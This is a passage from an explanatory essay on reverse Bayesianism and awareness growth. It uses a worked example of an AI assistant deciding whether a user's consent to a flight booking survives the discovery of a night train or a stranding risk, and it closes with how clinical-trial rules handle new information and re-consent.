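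This doesn't depend on Ana's particular figures. When someone learns of a new option and nothing else, the old options keep their scores, so their ranking relative to each other doesn't change.

The ratio rule does not determine the train's own score. If a, b, c and e are the shares of each group in which the train is on time, the train scores 100 × (0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.1e). The rule restricts only the groups' totals, so each share can be anything from 0 to 1. If the train is on time in nine tenths of every group, it scores 90, which is higher than the flight. If it is on time in seven tenths, it scores 70, which is lower than the flight but still higher than the coach. Both assignments satisfy the rule, as does one in which the train is never on time.

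Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, but they deny that this makes it worse than ordinary Bayesian theory. Bayesians can calculate what someone should believe after learning something only if they know her initial beliefs, which Bayesian theory doesn't supply. Savage derives those beliefs from her preferences, and Karni and Vierø would likewise derive the missing probabilities from her preferences over the enlarged set of bets.

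That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the assistant much. The assistant would need to know what Ana would prefer after hearing about the train, and she hasn't heard about it. The assistant could use the railway's punctuality record as a substitute. If nine trains in ten arrive on time, and Ana would accept that figure, the model predicts that she would prefer the train by 90 to 80.

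Even this prediction assumes that she cares only about being on time. If the train also has consequences that are new to her, such as waking up rested, predicting her choice requires their values as well as their probabilities, and the axioms determine values only for the consequences she already knew about.

If the assistant checked only whether Ana's old ranking still held, it would correctly find no change, but it would miss the comparison between the flight and the train, which might matter to her.

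### A new consequence: getting stranded

In a variant without the train, the assistant discovers that the flight has a late connection and that passengers who miss the second plane spend the night at an airport halfway. Ana had thought about arriving late but not about getting stranded.

Suppose getting stranded is worth -400 on her scale, where arriving late is worth 0 and arriving on time is worth 100. She would then be indifferent between certainly arriving late and a gamble with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of getting stranded, since 0.8 × 100 - 0.2 × 400 = 0. She badly wants to avoid getting stranded, but she would accept a small risk of it for a good enough chance of making her meeting.

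With three consequences and two options there are 3^2 = 9 conceivable states, five of them new. Suppose that only one of the five is feasible: the flight strands her and the coach would have been on time. Call its probability d. The old states keep their ratios, so their new probabilities are their old ones multiplied by the same number k. This time they don't add up to 1, because the new state takes up d. They add up to 1 - d, so k = 1 - d, and each old state gives up the same fraction of its probability. The scores are now:

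- Flight: 100 × 0.8 × (1 - d) - 400d = 80 - 480d
- Coach: 100 × 0.6 × (1 - d) + 100d = 60 + 40d

They are equal when 520d = 20, which is when d = 1/26, or about 3.8%.

| Chance of getting stranded | Flight | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 1/26 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 64 |

At d = 0.1, the old states have probabilities 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, in the same proportions as before. Ana hasn't changed her mind about anything she had already considered. If she could be sure of not getting stranded, she would still score the flight at 80 and the coach at 60. But the coach now scores twice as high as the flight, so her reason for asking for a flight is gone.

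This is compatible with awareness consistency, which preserves her old preference between two bets only if both bets give the same result in every new state. In the new state, the flight leaves Ana at an airport and the coach gets her to her meeting, so the axiom doesn't restrict how she now ranks them.

Other numbers can also produce a reversal. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) showed in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment* that when new consequences appear, Karni and Vierø's model permits arbitrary reversals of preference among the options a person can actually take, even if an outside observer can work out how she ranks the consequences from best to worst.

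The assistant is in much the same position as that observer. It can safely assume that Ana would rather be late than stranded, but that doesn't settle which ticket she would want. If getting stranded is worth v to her, the flight's lead over the coach is 20 - (120 - v)d, which disappears when d = 20 / (120 - v):

| Value of getting stranded | The coach wins once d exceeds |
|---|---|
| -100 | 9.1% |
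| -400 | 3.8% |
| -2,000 | 0.9% |

Being stranded is worse than being late in all three rows, but how much worse differs from row to row, and the threshold varies by a factor of almost ten.

Schipper thinks that Chambers and Hayashi's criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to reverse Bayesianism as such. That may well be right, but the assistant still can't infer "she would still choose the flight" from "her old beliefs still hold". The ratio rule concerns the relative probabilities of old states, and no rule of that kind can guarantee how she ranks two options whose outcomes differ in a new state.

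Unlike the ratio rule, the 3.8% threshold also depends on expected utility theory. In their follow-up, Karni and Vierø derive the same rule for people who have definite probabilities but don't necessarily rank gambles by their average value. They did so partly because experiments have found many systematic departures from expected utility. If Ana is one of those people and gives rare disasters especially heavy weight, she may switch to the coach well before d reaches 3.8%.

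Discovering that she could get stranded threatens her consent more than discovering the train does. The train is a new alternative to the flight, and she may or may not prefer it. But a large enough risk of getting stranded makes the flight worse than the coach, which she told the assistant not to book.

### A new link between things she already knew

Ana might instead have known what it is to be stranded but believed it couldn't happen on this trip, perhaps because she thought the flight was direct. In that case, C contained three consequences from the start. She could have described all nine states, but gave five of them zero probability. When the assistant finds out about the connection, one of those five becomes feasible.

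As with the filmgoer's discovery of dramas, conditionalisation can't model this change, but the ratio rule can. The rule again multiplies the probabilities of the old states by 1 - d, and the ranking again flips at d = 1/26.

Karni and Vierø don't count a new link as full awareness growth, because the person could already conceive of the possibility and merely thought it couldn't happen. Other economists do call that unawareness. The assistant rarely has to decide between these views, because it would seldom know whether Ana had dismissed the risk or never thought of it, and the scores are the same either way.

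People also discover that a known link doesn't exist, and then the rule turns back into ordinary conditionalisation. If a closed road means that the coach can't be on time, Ana strikes out "both on time" and "coach only". The other two states had probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, which scale up to 0.75 and 0.25, so the coach scores 0 and the flight 75. (The flight loses five points because, on Ana's figures, it is slightly less likely to be on time when the coach is late.)

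A single discovery can add some states and remove others. The 2013 theorem about new consequences assumes that every old state remains feasible, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, drop that assumption. Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure he will be ready to compete by next year but not by next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month and will otherwise be ready by next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, so he certainly won't compete next month and may never compete again. The discovery adds a state in which the drug ends his career and removes the state in which it makes him ready next month.

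Karni and colleagues prove that the ratio rule then holds only among the old states that survive. In the athlete's case only one survives, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule does not constrain his new beliefs. If he had agreed to take the drug to compete next month, that reason would be gone, because he can now do no better with the drug than without it.

They add that it can matter whether the person makes such a change in one step or two. An athlete who has learned that the drug might end his career, but not yet that it rules out next month, may still want to take it. Similarly, if the assistant told Ana about the train first and only later told her that the airline had cancelled the flight, her answer to the first message would not reliably show what she wanted after the second.

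### What it would take to fill in the missing numbers

The ratio rule never fully determines the new probabilities. To fill in the rest, *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) proposes assuming that the result of one option carries no information about the results of the others, as with separate slot machines.

An act event is the set of states in which a given option has a given consequence, such as "the train is late". Act independence is the assumption that act events for different options are statistically independent. The probability of a state is then the product of the probabilities of its act events.

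This gives a short formula for a new option. If the train is on time with probability r, an old state with probability p splits into one state with probability rp, in which the train is on time, and one with probability (1 - r)p, in which it is late. The ratio rule fixes the size of each group and act independence fixes how each group divides, so only r remains open. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns r when she discovers the option.

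For Ana's immediate choice, that assumption does all the work. If she is going to buy one ticket and cares only about being on time, the train's score is 100r, whether or not its delays have anything to do with the plane's. Act independence becomes important only when she wants to know how the options would turn out together, for example because she might keep the train in reserve in case the airline cancels her flight. Here are two ways in which the train could be on time 70% of the time:

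| Old state | Probability | Train also on time, if independent | Train also on time, if storms stop planes and trains alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Flight only | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Coach only | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both columns satisfy the ratio rule and give the train a score of 70. The train is a decent fallback if its punctuality is independent of the flight's, because it will then be on time on 70% of the days when the flight is late. In the other column, it is never on time on those days, so it is useless as a fallback.

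Act independence is often false, because the outcomes of different options can share a cause. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas explodes, but that a person's risks of contracting HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Ways of travelling between the same two cities on the same night look more like the HIV example.

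Read strictly, act independence applies to old options as well as new ones, so it conflicts with Ana's own figures. She thinks the flight is on time with probability 0.8, the coach with probability 0.6, and both with probability 0.5. If the flight and the coach were independent, the probability that both are on time would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The ratio rule requires her to keep the 0.5, so she can't satisfy both that rule and act independence. The formula for the train needs only a weaker assumption, that the train is independent of how the flight and the coach jointly turn out, however closely those two are related.

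Without even that weaker assumption, she needs more information. For each old state, Chakravarty and colleagues show that she must know the correlation, ρ, between that state and the train being on time. The probability that both occur is then

rp + ρ × √(r(1 - r)p(1 - p)).

The first term is the answer under independence, and the second corrects for correlation. For example, p = 0.1 and r = 0.7 for the state in which neither the flight nor the coach is on time. Under independence, there is a 7% chance that only the train is on time. A mild correlation of -0.2 reduces that to about 4%. Few travellers could say whether the correlation was -0.2 or zero, and an assistant probably couldn't find out from timetables.

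A new consequence can require still more information. If both the flight and the coach could strand Ana, she would need to know the risk of both happening together as well as the two separate risks. The problem is simpler when only the flight can strand her, but the threshold still depends on how often the coach would be on time in those cases. The 3.8% threshold is correct only if the coach would always be on time when the flight stranded her. If getting stranded is independent of whether the coach is on time, the coach is on time in 60% of those cases, which is its overall rate. The coach's score then stays at 60 whatever d is, and the flight's score, 80 - 480d, falls below that once d exceeds 1/24, or about 4.2%. If the bad weather that strands planes always delays coaches too, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

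So even if the assistant knows nothing about how the coach and the connection are related, it can place the threshold between 3.8% and 4.8%, provided it is right about Ana's values and her old probabilities. It still needs an estimate of d, which neither the ratio rule nor act independence supplies, so it would have to look up how often passengers on that flight miss the connection.

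## Checking whether the old beliefs still hold

The ratio rule left the flight at 80 and the coach at 60 when Ana learned about the train, because it assumed that the discovery told her nothing new about either of them. Sometimes a discovery does. Suppose the night train isn't in the normal timetable. The railway has put on an emergency service for tonight, and railways rarely do that unless something has gone wrong with the other ways of travelling. The likeliest explanation is trouble at the airport. If Ana knew about the service, her four probabilities might change like this:

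| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Flight only | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Coach only | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The flight is now on time with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, so it scores 50. The coach is on time with probability 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 and still scores 60. Ana chose the flight over the coach because it was more likely to get her there on time, and now it isn't. Her consent therefore loses its basis, even if she can't sleep on trains and would never take one.

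An assistant could easily miss this if it asks only whether Ana would prefer the train. It will correctly answer no and then mistakenly buy the flight. The ratio rule leads to the same mistake because it doesn't allow the change in the table, where "flight only" used to be three times as likely as "coach only" and is now the less likely of the two.

### How a new possibility can be evidence about old ones

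Steele and Stefánsson give three counterexamples to the ratio rule.

One example comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether they would always measure the speed of light at 300,000 kilometres per second or whether the result would depend on their own motion, but they had never considered special relativity. When they became aware of the theory and accepted it, their relative confidence in the two hypotheses changed. This example is weaker than it looks because the physicists also accepted the theory, which normally takes ordinary evidence.

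The next example avoids that problem. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You are now less confident that they are having an affair, relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends.

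For example, suppose you gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and a warm friendship 0.2. You now give the party 0.5 and assume that only warm friends would plan one. The other 0.5 divides in the old ratio of 4 to 1, which leaves 0.4 for an affair and 0.1 for a warm friendship without a party. Warm friendship now has 0.6 in total, so it has gone from a quarter as likely as an affair to one and a half times as likely.

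In the third example, the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely before she realised that the film's language could be hard or easy. She expects easy language because she considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she is 80% confident that the language is easy, and thinks that 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones are thrillers, her probability for a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. This example is the closest of the three to Ana's case, because adding an option is also a refinement.

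In each example, the new possibility is evidence that favours one old possibility over another, as ordinary news might. Karni and Vierø's model makes this hard to represent, because its states record only what each option would lead to. The railway's decision to run an extra train isn't a consequence of any option, so it can't be part of a state. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible within the restricted models its advocates use.

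There is a natural fallback, which is to keep the old credences on the assumption that things are as the person used to think. Steele and Stefánsson call this Awareness Rigidity and write it as

P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A).

P and P⁺ are her credences before and after, A is any old proposition, and T\* is the narrowest new proposition that covers everything she used to think possible. The party numbers satisfy the fallback because, given that there is no party, an affair still has probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But in a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so T\* is certain and every old credence must stay the same. The filmgoer's 0.62 and Ana's new probabilities violate this requirement. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether someone could rationally violate the fallback after an expansion.

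### What defenders of the rule can reply

A defender might say that the old propositions have changed. "They are having an affair" meant one thing before you thought of the party and means another now, so the rule never required you to keep its old ratio to anything. This reply is tempting because the ratio of 4 to 1 does survive between an affair and a friendship *without a party*. But people ordinarily think they are doubting the same thing they believed an hour ago, and Steele and Stefánsson think the reply is ad hoc. It could also make the rule empty because, as Mahtani points out in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), if every discovery replaces all the old propositions, there are no old ratios left to preserve.

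Another possible reply is that the filmgoer was merely correcting a mistake, because she already thought the owner simple-minded and so should have expected a simple film all along. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but she got the idea that a film can be simple in its language only when her awareness grew.

The most promising reply divides the change into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the ratios the same, and then learns something, which changes them in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing seems to happen at the second step. The filmgoer receives no message about the owner or the film, so her learning would be oddly spontaneous.

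Their objection works less well for Ana. She would become aware that railways sometimes run emergency trains, and she would also learn that one is running tonight, which is new evidence. So a defender can say that the ratio rule correctly describes the first step and that ordinary learning explains the rest. That may rescue the rule as a theory of awareness growth, but it doesn't help an assistant that stops after the first step. The assistant discovers both facts at once and has to take account of both before it buys anything.

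### Why the old probabilities aren't enough

Mahtani uses two cases that look identical when described formally to argue that no rule of the usual kind can specify exactly when to keep the ratios.

In one example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to it being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

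In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give "lion" 0.5. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

With illustrative figures for the new possibilities, these seem to be the right reactions:

| Case | Before | After |
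|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

The landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and the probability of "a tenant" rises to 0.6. Heads and lion stop being equally likely, because learning about a different engraving shouldn't make anyone think the coin is biased towards tails.

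The unrestricted ratio rule fails in both cases. You gave "Bob" and "a tenant" the same credence, so you would have to keep them equal even after becoming aware of the other tenant, and you would have to give that new possibility no credence.

Steele and Stefánsson's own restriction does better. On the version that Mahtani discusses, the ratio between A and B has to stay the same only if the new possibility N is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison, which means that one of these conditions holds:

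- N rules out both A and B.
- P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

The other tenant is incompatible with both the landlord and Bob, so the restriction preserves the ratio of their probabilities while letting the probability of "a tenant" rise, which is correct. But Stonehenge is also incompatible with both heads and lion, so the restriction keeps those two equally probable. If Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.1, heads must fall to 0.45, when it should stay at 0.5 for a fair coin. Because the two cases have the same structure and starting probabilities, Mahtani sees no formal restriction that could get both right.

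Mahtani argues that the two versions differ in your attitude towards the possibility you hadn't thought of. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals him to be another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the flat looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed in this cosy flat and your friends tell you all their news. The other tenant hadn't crossed your mind in either version, so something else must explain the difference. Mahtani's answer is that you already had dispositions towards the idea, for example to accept or refuse a bet on it if someone had offered you one.

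She leaves open whether these dispositions amount to credences. If they do, ordinary conditionalisation can explain how your beliefs change when new evidence prompts the discovery. But that comes close to denying that you were ever unaware of the possibility. It also leaves out cases in which a thought simply occurs to you and your credences change without new evidence, which Mahtani treats as a general problem for Bayesians. She doesn't try to cover radically new concepts either.

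Her argument matters for Ana even if the theory of dispositions is incomplete. A timetabled train and an emergency train can leave the assistant with the same two old options and the same four old probabilities, but only the emergency train is bad news about the flight. A rule based only on these probabilities can't distinguish the two cases. Ana's likely surprise would be a better guide. If she heard about a regular night train, she would probably think "oh, of course", but an emergency service would make her ask why it was running.

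### Whether ordinary Bayesianism is enough

If people already have attitudes towards what they haven't thought of, perhaps no special rule is needed. De Canson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from the principle in probability theory that anyone with a credence in a proposition also has a credence in its negation. Someone who wonders whether her wrapped book is a novel or poetry therefore also has a credence in its being neither, whether or not her awareness ever grows.

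De Canson can therefore treat every discovery as a refinement. Thinking of short stories splits "neither a novel nor poetry", just as thinking of prose poems splits "poetry". The set of possibilities never grows, and the person becomes better at telling them apart. Someone who is certain that every book is a novel or poetry doesn't fit this account. De Canson replies that this person has made a logical mistake, and that orthodox Bayesianism already has a well-known problem with people who make logical mistakes.

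De Canson takes up only the question of how to represent awareness growth, and says in a footnote that which rules should govern it is a separate question. Schipper nevertheless lists de Canson's argument as a defence of the ratio rule. Calling the discovery of the emergency train a refinement doesn't settle what Ana should think about her flight. Conditionalisation would settle it if, for each of her four states, she already had a credence that the railway was running such a train. Someone who had only ever thought about a plane and a coach probably has no such credences, though on Mahtani's view she may have dispositions that could stand in for them.

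### Weaker rules

Several economists have kept part of the ratio rule and relaxed the rest. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) proposes a rule he calls extended Bayesianism for people who become aware of something and learn something at the same time. The person first extends her old credences to cover the new possibilities without changing any totals, and then conditionalises on what she has learned.

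His example is a patient who gives probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. The doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2.

1. The patient splits the 1/4 for C between the variants, say 1/8 each.
2. He strikes out C2, which leaves a total of 7/8.
3. He divides by 7/8 and gets 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence ruled out no part of either. But A was twice as likely as C and is now four times as likely. Piermont proves that, for finite sets of states, the ratio of E to F stays the same if the evidence rules out no part of either. He also proves that if the evidence rules out part of F only, E can't become less likely relative to F. The original ratio rule is the special case in which the person becomes more aware but learns nothing else.

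He also gives an example in which a new concept alone changes a belief, as evidence would. You are playing cards with someone whose moves make no sense under the rules, and you conclude that she is irrational. Then you discover that the game has two variants. You learn nothing definite about the rules of either, but it is now much more likely that she is playing sensibly by the rules she has in mind.

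Piermont's rule permits the change in Ana's probabilities but puts almost no limit on it. C2 was part of C, whereas each of Ana's four old states could come true with or without the emergency train. Piermont calls this kind of evidence a paradigm shift and shows that, in such cases, his rule requires only that anything that had zero probability before still has zero probability.

So the assistant needs one more ingredient, which is how likely the railway would be to run an emergency train in each state. These figures produce the change described at the start:

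| State | Old probability | Chance of an emergency train | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.5 | 7% | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| Flight only | 0.3 | 5% | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Coach only | 0.1 | 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.1, and dividing each one by 0.1 gives the last column. An emergency train has a 25% chance of running when the flight is late and a 6.25% chance (0.05 / 0.8) when the flight is on time, so it is four times as likely to run when the flight is late. That turns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a punctual flight into even odds. The coach stays at 60 because the emergency train has the same 10% chance of running whether the coach is on time or late.

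Ana's new probabilities depend only on the relative sizes of these chances, so they would be the same if every chance were ten times smaller. As long as the train isn't evidence about the coach, the flight falls level with the coach when the flight's odds of being on time drop to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. Those odds start at 4 to 1, so this happens when an emergency train is 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7, times as likely on a day when the flight is late as on a day when it is on time. The assistant can't know this ratio precisely, but it can often tell whether it is closer to 1 or to 10.

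The generalisation by Karni and colleagues keeps the ratios only among the old states that remain possible. This works if the airport has closed. "Both on time" and "flight only" disappear, the other two states remain equally likely, and the flight scores 0 and the coach 50. It doesn't work if the airport is merely in trouble, because all four states remain possible and the flight's score returns to 80.

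They treat the two situations so differently because evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support one, never prove it. They therefore find it reasonable to keep one's relative beliefs when nothing has been falsified. That seems too strict for Ana, because the emergency train falsifies nothing but should still make her less confident in her flight. They could add an ordinary Bayesian update afterwards, but then that update alone would determine how her confidence changes.

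They also observe that people disagree about what a discovery rules out, which is more useful to the assistant. Many people took modern genetics to refute Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, but Trofim Lysenko revived the theory in the Soviet Union in the 1930s. The assistant and Ana could similarly disagree about what an emergency train implies, since Ana may know that the railway puts one on for every football final.

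Schipper asks why a person should trust her old probability ratios after learning that they were based on an incomplete set of possibilities. He suggests that the ratio rule suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones, and he offers a model in which a person can drop her old beliefs. In this model, she has several candidate sets of probabilities, has a degree of confidence in each, and acts on the one she finds most likely.

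Suppose Ana is 90% confident in her original probabilities and 10% confident in the gloomier ones, on which the flight scores 50. She acts on the original ones because she considers them more likely. Then she learns about a train, and she can think of ten equally likely ways to extend her original probabilities to cover it but only one way to extend the gloomier ones. Each of the ten gets 9%, while the gloomier set keeps its 10%. The gloomier set is now the most likely candidate, so she switches to it, and the flight's score falls from 80 to 50. She followed the ratio rule at every step, including when she divided up her confidence, but to an outsider she seems to have broken it.

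This depends on Ana choosing one candidate and ignoring the rest. If she averaged over them, the flight would score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 both before and after, and she would have no reason to change her mind. The model shows one way a shaky belief could be abandoned, but it doesn't show that Ana's should be. It gives the assistant a reason to be careful when Ana's confidence in the flight was only a guess.

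### What people do in the laboratory

The theories differ on what people should do. Becker and colleagues tested how people behave and presented their first two experiments at a conference in 2023.

The first had 344 participants, all students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. They watched 20 draws from a real urn containing 24 balls worth 80 each and 36 balls worth 190 each, and then estimated how common each kind was. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. These balls were worth 15 each in some sessions and 375 each in others. Participants estimated the proportions again.

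It is hard to surprise people in an experiment without deceiving them, so the researchers ran two versions. In one, they didn't mention that new balls might be added, but the additions didn't affect what participants could earn from the first urn. In the other, the additions did affect those earnings, but participants had been warned about them.

If participants had known exactly what was in the urn, the extra balls should have lowered their estimates by 8 percentage points for the balls worth 80 and 12 points for those worth 190. Their estimates fell by about 8 to 10 points and 11 to 14 points, respectively. On average, the ratio between the two estimates barely changed. In one of the four groups, where the surprise affected earnings and the new balls were valuable, the change in the ratio was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.043). The average change in that group was tiny,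 but the ratio moved in one direction for 61 of the 100 participants and in the other for only 29.

The second experiment tested 174 students at Warwick Business School. They drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which held between two and four colours. After every draw, they estimated the share of each colour they had seen and the total share of colours they hadn't. When a new colour appeared, the ratios among the old ones did not change significantly after correction for multiple tests. But the students weren't perfect Bayesians, because the combined share they gave to the new colour and any still unseen exceeded the share they had previously given to unseen colours.

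These results support the rule less than they seem to. In the first experiment, adding balls didn't remove or alter any of the old ones, so keeping the ratio was correct, and it took no thought about the old outcomes. In the second experiment, many participants left their old estimates unchanged, which the researchers think may be due to a button that filled in their previous answers. *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, acknowledges that the rule's prediction is generally indistinguishable from a null result, because the rule assumes that new events carry no information about past ones.

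In the follow-up, the contents of the urns could change. That is closer to Ana's emergency train, because a surprise could now mean that the old estimates were out of date. Participants in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* gave up their old beliefs only when such a change was possible, and even then only eventually. If travellers are equally slow, Ana might hear about an emergency train and still want her flight because she hadn't yet worked out what the train implied. So her first reaction to the news might not reliably show what she would want after thinking about it.

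### A check the assistant can use

Before relying on Ana's old comparison, the assistant should check whether the new option's existence is evidence about the options she has already compared. It should find out why the new option is available and whether that reason would be more likely if something were wrong with one of the old options.

| What the assistant finds | Evidence about the flight? |
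|---|---|
| A night train that has run every night for years | Hardly any |
| A new night train that the railway announced last spring | Hardly any |
| An emergency train for tonight only | Yes, probably bad |
| An offer from the airline to move tonight's passengers to tomorrow for free | Yes, almost certainly bad |

If discovering the train hardly changes what Ana believes about the flight and the coach, their scores stand, and the assistant only has to compare the train with the flight. If it does change those beliefs, the assistant has to score the flight and the coach again, whatever Ana thinks of trains. A discovery can also strengthen her reason for choosing the flight, by making the flight look better or the coach look worse.

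The assistant can often look up the flight instead of guessing. If the airport reports long delays, they are a better reason to doubt the flight than the train's presence. If the flight is running normally and the railway put on the train for a football final, the ratio rule is safe to use again. If the assistant can't find out why the train is running, it should treat Ana's old probabilities as doubtful, because an emergency service is more likely on a bad day for flying.

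## How medicine decides which new options people must hear about

By now the assistant may have a fair idea of how the train compares with the flight. It still has to decide whether the train matters enough that Ana must hear about it, and medicine has two tests for that:

- *The willingness test.* A new treatment appears after someone has joined a clinical trial. The researchers ask whether the news might affect her willingness to continue.
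- *The professional test.* A treatment exists, but a patient who is about to decide hasn't heard of it. In the UK, the doctor must mention it if, in her professional judgement, it is a reasonable alternative.

The professional test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). The two tests can give different results for the same drug. Ana is like the trial volunteer in that she has already agreed to something, but also like the patient in that the train may have been running for years without her thinking of it.

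### The promise to pass on news

US federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers, before they join a study, about any appropriate alternative treatments that might be better for them. "When appropriate", researchers must also promise to tell volunteers about "significant new findings" that "may relate to the subject's willingness to continue participation" (45 CFR 46.116(c)(5)). The matching rule for trials of drugs and medical devices, 21 CFR 50.25(b)(5), is almost identical.

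Because of this promise, a volunteer who hears nothing can reasonably assume that nothing significant has come up. If she stays without comment, she is relying on the researchers to keep their word. Ana's assistant never made such a promise, though she may well assume that it would speak up.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts treatments that become available during a trial as examples of significant new findings, though a new treatment isn't obviously a "finding", especially if another company developed it. SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), which contains recommendations from the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research volunteers, does the same. Its examples include the approval of a new drug for the condition under study, and the discovery that a trial drug makes an alternative less effective or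 rules it out later. The volunteer may already have known about that alternative, but she now has a reason to think about it soon, because she could lose it by staying in the trial. Similarly, Ana is less likely to take the train once she has bought a nonrefundable plane ticket.

The words "may relate to" set a low bar, since the news only has to be capable of affecting someone's willingness. "Significant" raises it somewhat. SACHRP suggests considering whether a reasonable person would find the information important. That will usually work, but a volunteer who dreads needles would care a great deal that a new drug comes as a tablet, even if a reasonable person might not.

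The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, published in 2016 by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), are stricter than the American rules. Guideline 9 requires researchers to "renew the informed consent" of each participant if new information could affect their willingness to continue, and the commentary gives information about alternatives as an example. So if a new drug appears that American researchers would have to tell participants about, researchers who follow CIOMS must also ask participants to decide again whether to continue.

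The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, takes a position in between. It says researchers should tell participants in good time, and record that they did so and that the participants are still willing to continue. Whether participants also need to repeat the consent process is judged separately and depends partly on the stage of the trial.

Even CIOMS doesn't require researchers to tell participants everything that could change their minds. Its commentary notes that in most trials neither researchers nor participants see interim results until the study is over. This is presumably because early results can mislead, and participants who saw them might leave before anyone had a reliable answer. The assistant has no comparable reason not to tell Ana about the train.

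### Telling people and asking them again

SACHRP distinguishes telling participants something new from asking them to consent again. Re-consent repeats the whole consent process, with a document that contains everything the regulations require and replaces the original. Telling can be as simple as a conversation or a short addendum to the old form. It doesn't have to meet the legal standard for informed consent, but it lets participants reconsider whether to stay in the study. US regulations require telling but don't mention re-consent, so SACHRP leaves the method to the institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that oversees the study.

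The committee's table of scenarios, which HHS also publishes, sorts news by how much it matters:

- A minor change probably wouldn't alter how anyone weighs the risks and benefits, or their willingness to take part.
- A significant change might.
- A major change alters the overall balance of risks and benefits, and probably would affect people's willingness.

For people who have already enrolled, and for news that can wait a while, the table suggests these methods:

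| Stage of the study | Minor change | Significant change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still recruiting | Conversation | Signed information sheet | Full consent form |
| Recruitment over, treatment continuing | Conversation | Signed information sheet | Signed information sheet |
| Treatment over | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |

Researchers note each conversation in the study's records. If the news is urgent, they speak to participants first and collect any signatures afterwards.

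The bottom row makes sense if consent can lapse only for what has yet to happen. Once the treatment is over, a participant has little left to authorise, so even a major change calls only for a conversation. (The table makes an exception for things like implants, which stay in the body after the operation.)

The column for major changes is harder to explain. A participant who is still taking the trial drug gets the full form if the study is still recruiting and a short sheet if it isn't, even though her decision is the same. The reason is probably administrative, since a study that is still recruiting has to rewrite its full form for newcomers anyway. The table is therefore a guide to sensible practice, but it doesn't show exactly when consent lapses.

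*Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a tip sheet for IRBs at the US National Institutes of Health, reprints the table and has boards decide how and how soon to tell participants, and which of them to tell. The University of Kentucky's *Communicating New Information to Previously Enrolled Participants* (2025) notes that a new risk may affect only the people taking one of the treatments in a trial. But if the trial is blinded, so that participants don't know which treatment they are on, researchers have to tell everyone.

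SACHRP allows an IRB to let researchers wait until a participant's next scheduled visit to tell her the news, unless someone is in immediate danger. That would be hard to justify if her consent lapsed the moment the news came out, because she may keep taking the trial drug until the visit. SACHRP seems to assume that her earlier consent stands until she has heard the news and had a chance to leave. But waiting is safe only if nothing irreversible happens first, so the assistant can't justify waiting to tell Ana until after it has bought a nonrefundable ticket.

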